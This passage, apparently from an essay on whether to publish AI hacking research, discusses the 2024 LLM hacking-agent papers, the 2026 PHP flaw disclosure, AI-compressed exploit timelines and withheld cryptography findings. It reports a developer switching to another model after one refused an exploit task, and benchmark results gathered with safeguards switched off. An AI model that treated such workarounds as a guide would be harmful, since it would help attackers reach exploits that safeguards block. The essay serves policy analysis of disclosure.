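Thirteen of the 15 systems were published with some discussion of ethics, though only one paper mentioned an ethics board. The most common argument for publishing, made in 60% of cases, was that defenders need to prepare for attackers who use AI. A fifth of the papers played down the danger by saying their systems were not yet good enough for real-world use. Happe and Cito found this claim hard to reconcile with the results in one paper, which reported at least partial success in nine of ten simulated networks.

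Ten of the 16 papers came with full code, and three more included example prompts. The remaining three had neither, and all were by Kang's group. Withholding such material was unusual among researchers doing the same kind of work, though Fang and colleagues had defended it as common practice in security.

The sample is small, and Happe and Cito, who favour openness, wrote three of the ten papers with full code. They counted what researchers released but did not measure whether anyone misused it.

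They quote an argument from the paper on Cybench, another hacking benchmark, that others may be unable to reproduce a result even with open code, but secrecy can make reproducing it impossible. They also cite an older argument that restrictions hurt honest users most, because criminals can get equivalent tools on the black market.

The security industry has a precedent for something between release and secrecy. Companies that sell programs such as Cobalt Strike, which secretly control machines after a break-in, often check buyers' backgrounds first. The group did something similar, but less formal, when it offered its prompts on request. Happe and Cito don't think LLM agents belong in the same category as those programs. They accept that an agent acting by itself can do more damage, but would deal with this through safeguards such as having a person approve risky actions. That would help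 prevent accidents during honest use, but an attacker with the code could remove the approval step.

### Can an outline be enough for attackers?

Rohlf thought the group had published too little, but it may also have published too much. Withholding a prompt doesn't reduce the risk of announcing that an attack works and describing roughly how.

Something similar happened in October 2026 with two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, according to Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) in *PHP2Shell*. Their employer, Wiz, and another security company, Calif, had both found the flaws with the help of AI and reported them privately. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of coordination between researchers, maintainers and security companies before the fix came out.

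The plan went wrong on 20 October, when the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC, without any technical details. In response, the PHP project announced the release early and moved it forward by a day, to 14:00 on 21 October. Then, at around 20:00, about 18 hours before the fix was due, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against several targets. The video soon disappeared from Calif's page, but copies had already spread. Willison (2026), in *51 posts tagged "ai-security-research"*, quotes the PHP Foundation's conclusion that the video "contributed to accelerated development" of exploits.

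The PHP Foundation did not say how much time the video saved attackers, and other events coincided with it. Chainguard, a software company, shipped fixed versions before the agreed date, and its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) dated the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, three days before the video. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) argued that the reports of early attacks did not hold up.

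The damage seems to have been limited, at least at first. In *PHP2Shell*, a follow-up from Wiz, Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues (2026) reported on 27 October that the company had seen a small number of attempts, none of them successful. They had found no complete public exploit that worked against any given target, although some partners had privately shown them exploits that worked on a variety of targets. The number of exposed machines had fallen by about 67%. Wiz could only count attacks that its own systems detected.

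Like the 2024 papers, the video showed that an attack worked but didn't give full instructions. However, it concerned two specific flaws whose CVE numbers people already had. The papers described a general method, so a reader still had to build an agent and find something to attack. They also gave attackers no reason to hurry before a fix arrived. So the PHP case is better evidence about hints about a specific flaw than about papers like Kang's.

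Calif's *php2shell* (2026), which covers new flaws in PHP, recounts how the researcher Stefan Esser described a related flaw in 2004 but considered his exploit too critical to release. Two commercial firms later developed their own exploits and kept them private. The only others Calif knew of were fakes designed to attack the people who ran them. Withholding the exploit seems to have kept it from the general public, but not from skilled teams that knew the flaw existed. Esser's description was still useful to defenders in 2026, when questions based on his findings led Calif to the first new flaw within a few days.

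The PHP case also supports Kang's belief that a demonstration gets people to act. A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024, but work on a fix repeatedly stalled, partly because nobody knew how to exploit it. On 11 August 2026, Calif reported a working attack, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Fixing the flaw then became the top priority, and the patch came out 71 days after the report. But Calif gave its demonstration privately to the people who could write the fix, whereas Kang's group had no equivalent recipient.

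AI has since made small hints more useful. In July 2026, Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* described a serious flaw in the website software WordPress. The company had held back the details over a weekend so that users could update, but Calif and another team, Hacktron, each reproduced the whole attack in that time.

Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, had even less time. Willison reports that attackers were probing his website about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion. Madhavapeddy, quoted in Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), found that his own agents could work out the exploit from a rough idea of the problem. The model Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

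By 2026, withholding details often delayed attackers by a few days or less. The delay was probably longer in early 2024, when an attacker needed both GPT-4 and a good prompt.

### What the 2026 evidence settles

Rohlf's low estimate of the models is out of date. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could turn security patches into exploits for "N-days", which Kang's group called one-day vulnerabilities.

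The first test used 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Each model received the changed code and versions of the program from before and after the fix, but had no internet access and no description from the person who found the flaw. Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for eight of the 18, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The test used a standalone version of the component, so an attack on the full browser would have needed more work.

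The second test used 21 flaws in the core of Windows. The source code is secret, so the models worked from the compiled program and Microsoft's short public notice about each flaw. Mythos Preview again produced eight complete exploits, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine and cost about $2,000 in model fees. In an April 2024 study, the group had estimated a cost of $8.80, but most of the programs in that study were much easier targets than Windows.

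These tests nearly answer Rohlf's question about copying. The models could not look anything up, and the Windows flaws became public after their training data ended, so Mythos Preview must have worked out those exploits itself. The tests don't show what GPT-4 did in 2024, because it was a much weaker model and had web access.

Xiao and colleagues describe their set-up in detail but don't publish their prompts or exploits, and few outsiders have access to Mythos Preview. A separate benchmark, *ExploitGym*, supports the same conclusion. With safeguards switched off, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the benchmark's tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120.

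The results also support an April 2024 reply to Rohlf on the security mailing list Dailydave. Koshy (2024) said the important comparison was between the speed of exploits and the speed of patching, and expected patching to be slower. Xiao and colleagues note that Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a customer's devices. Mythos Preview took hours to write the exploits, though an attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection.

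Open-weight models have been catching up too, as Kang's group predicted. Willison cites an Anthropic test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, took control of the target program in 4% of attempts, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had never succeeded.

Criminals are using AI as well. On 11 May 2026, Google announced that it had disrupted a planned mass attack based on a previously unknown flaw, according to Adversary Wire's *First Confirmed AI-Built Zero-Day* (2026), an unsigned news briefing. A language model had written the exploit, a script for bypassing two-factor authentication. This is evidence of real misuse, although the model did less than Kang's agents, which carried out whole attacks.

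None of this shows that the 2024 papers helped or hurt anyone. Models became better at hacking mainly because AI companies trained stronger ones, and a criminal in 2026 has little use for a prompt written for GPT-4. Evidence of harm might be an attacker's tool that copied the group's design, or a rise in attempts to hack using OpenAI's service soon after a paper came out, which OpenAI was best placed to see. Evidence of benefit might be an AI company changing its safety tests, or an organisation patching faster, because of the papers.

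### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They gave even less detail than Kang's group had, withholding the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

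The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Kang's group had dealt with OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in what was disclosed. A government is better able to organise a response, but the US government has its own conflict of interest, because its intelligence agencies also break codes.

Anthropic and OpenAI justified the research much as Kang's group had. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

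The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was in 2024, because organisations can protect themselves without knowing what is wrong with the old algorithms. They can switch to the newer US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are not affected by the weaknesses. The companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They set no date for publishing their methods, but they can judge how much secrecy is still needed by how far the switch has progressed, a measure the group did not have for its 2024 papers.

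If a rough hint is enough for an AI agent to find a software flaw, naming a weak algorithm might be enough to start a similar search. But the secrecy also worsens the problem Rohlf described. A sceptical reader of the February 2024 paper could at least build an agent and try it on a test website, but a cryptographer without access to the government's information doesn't know which algorithm to examine.
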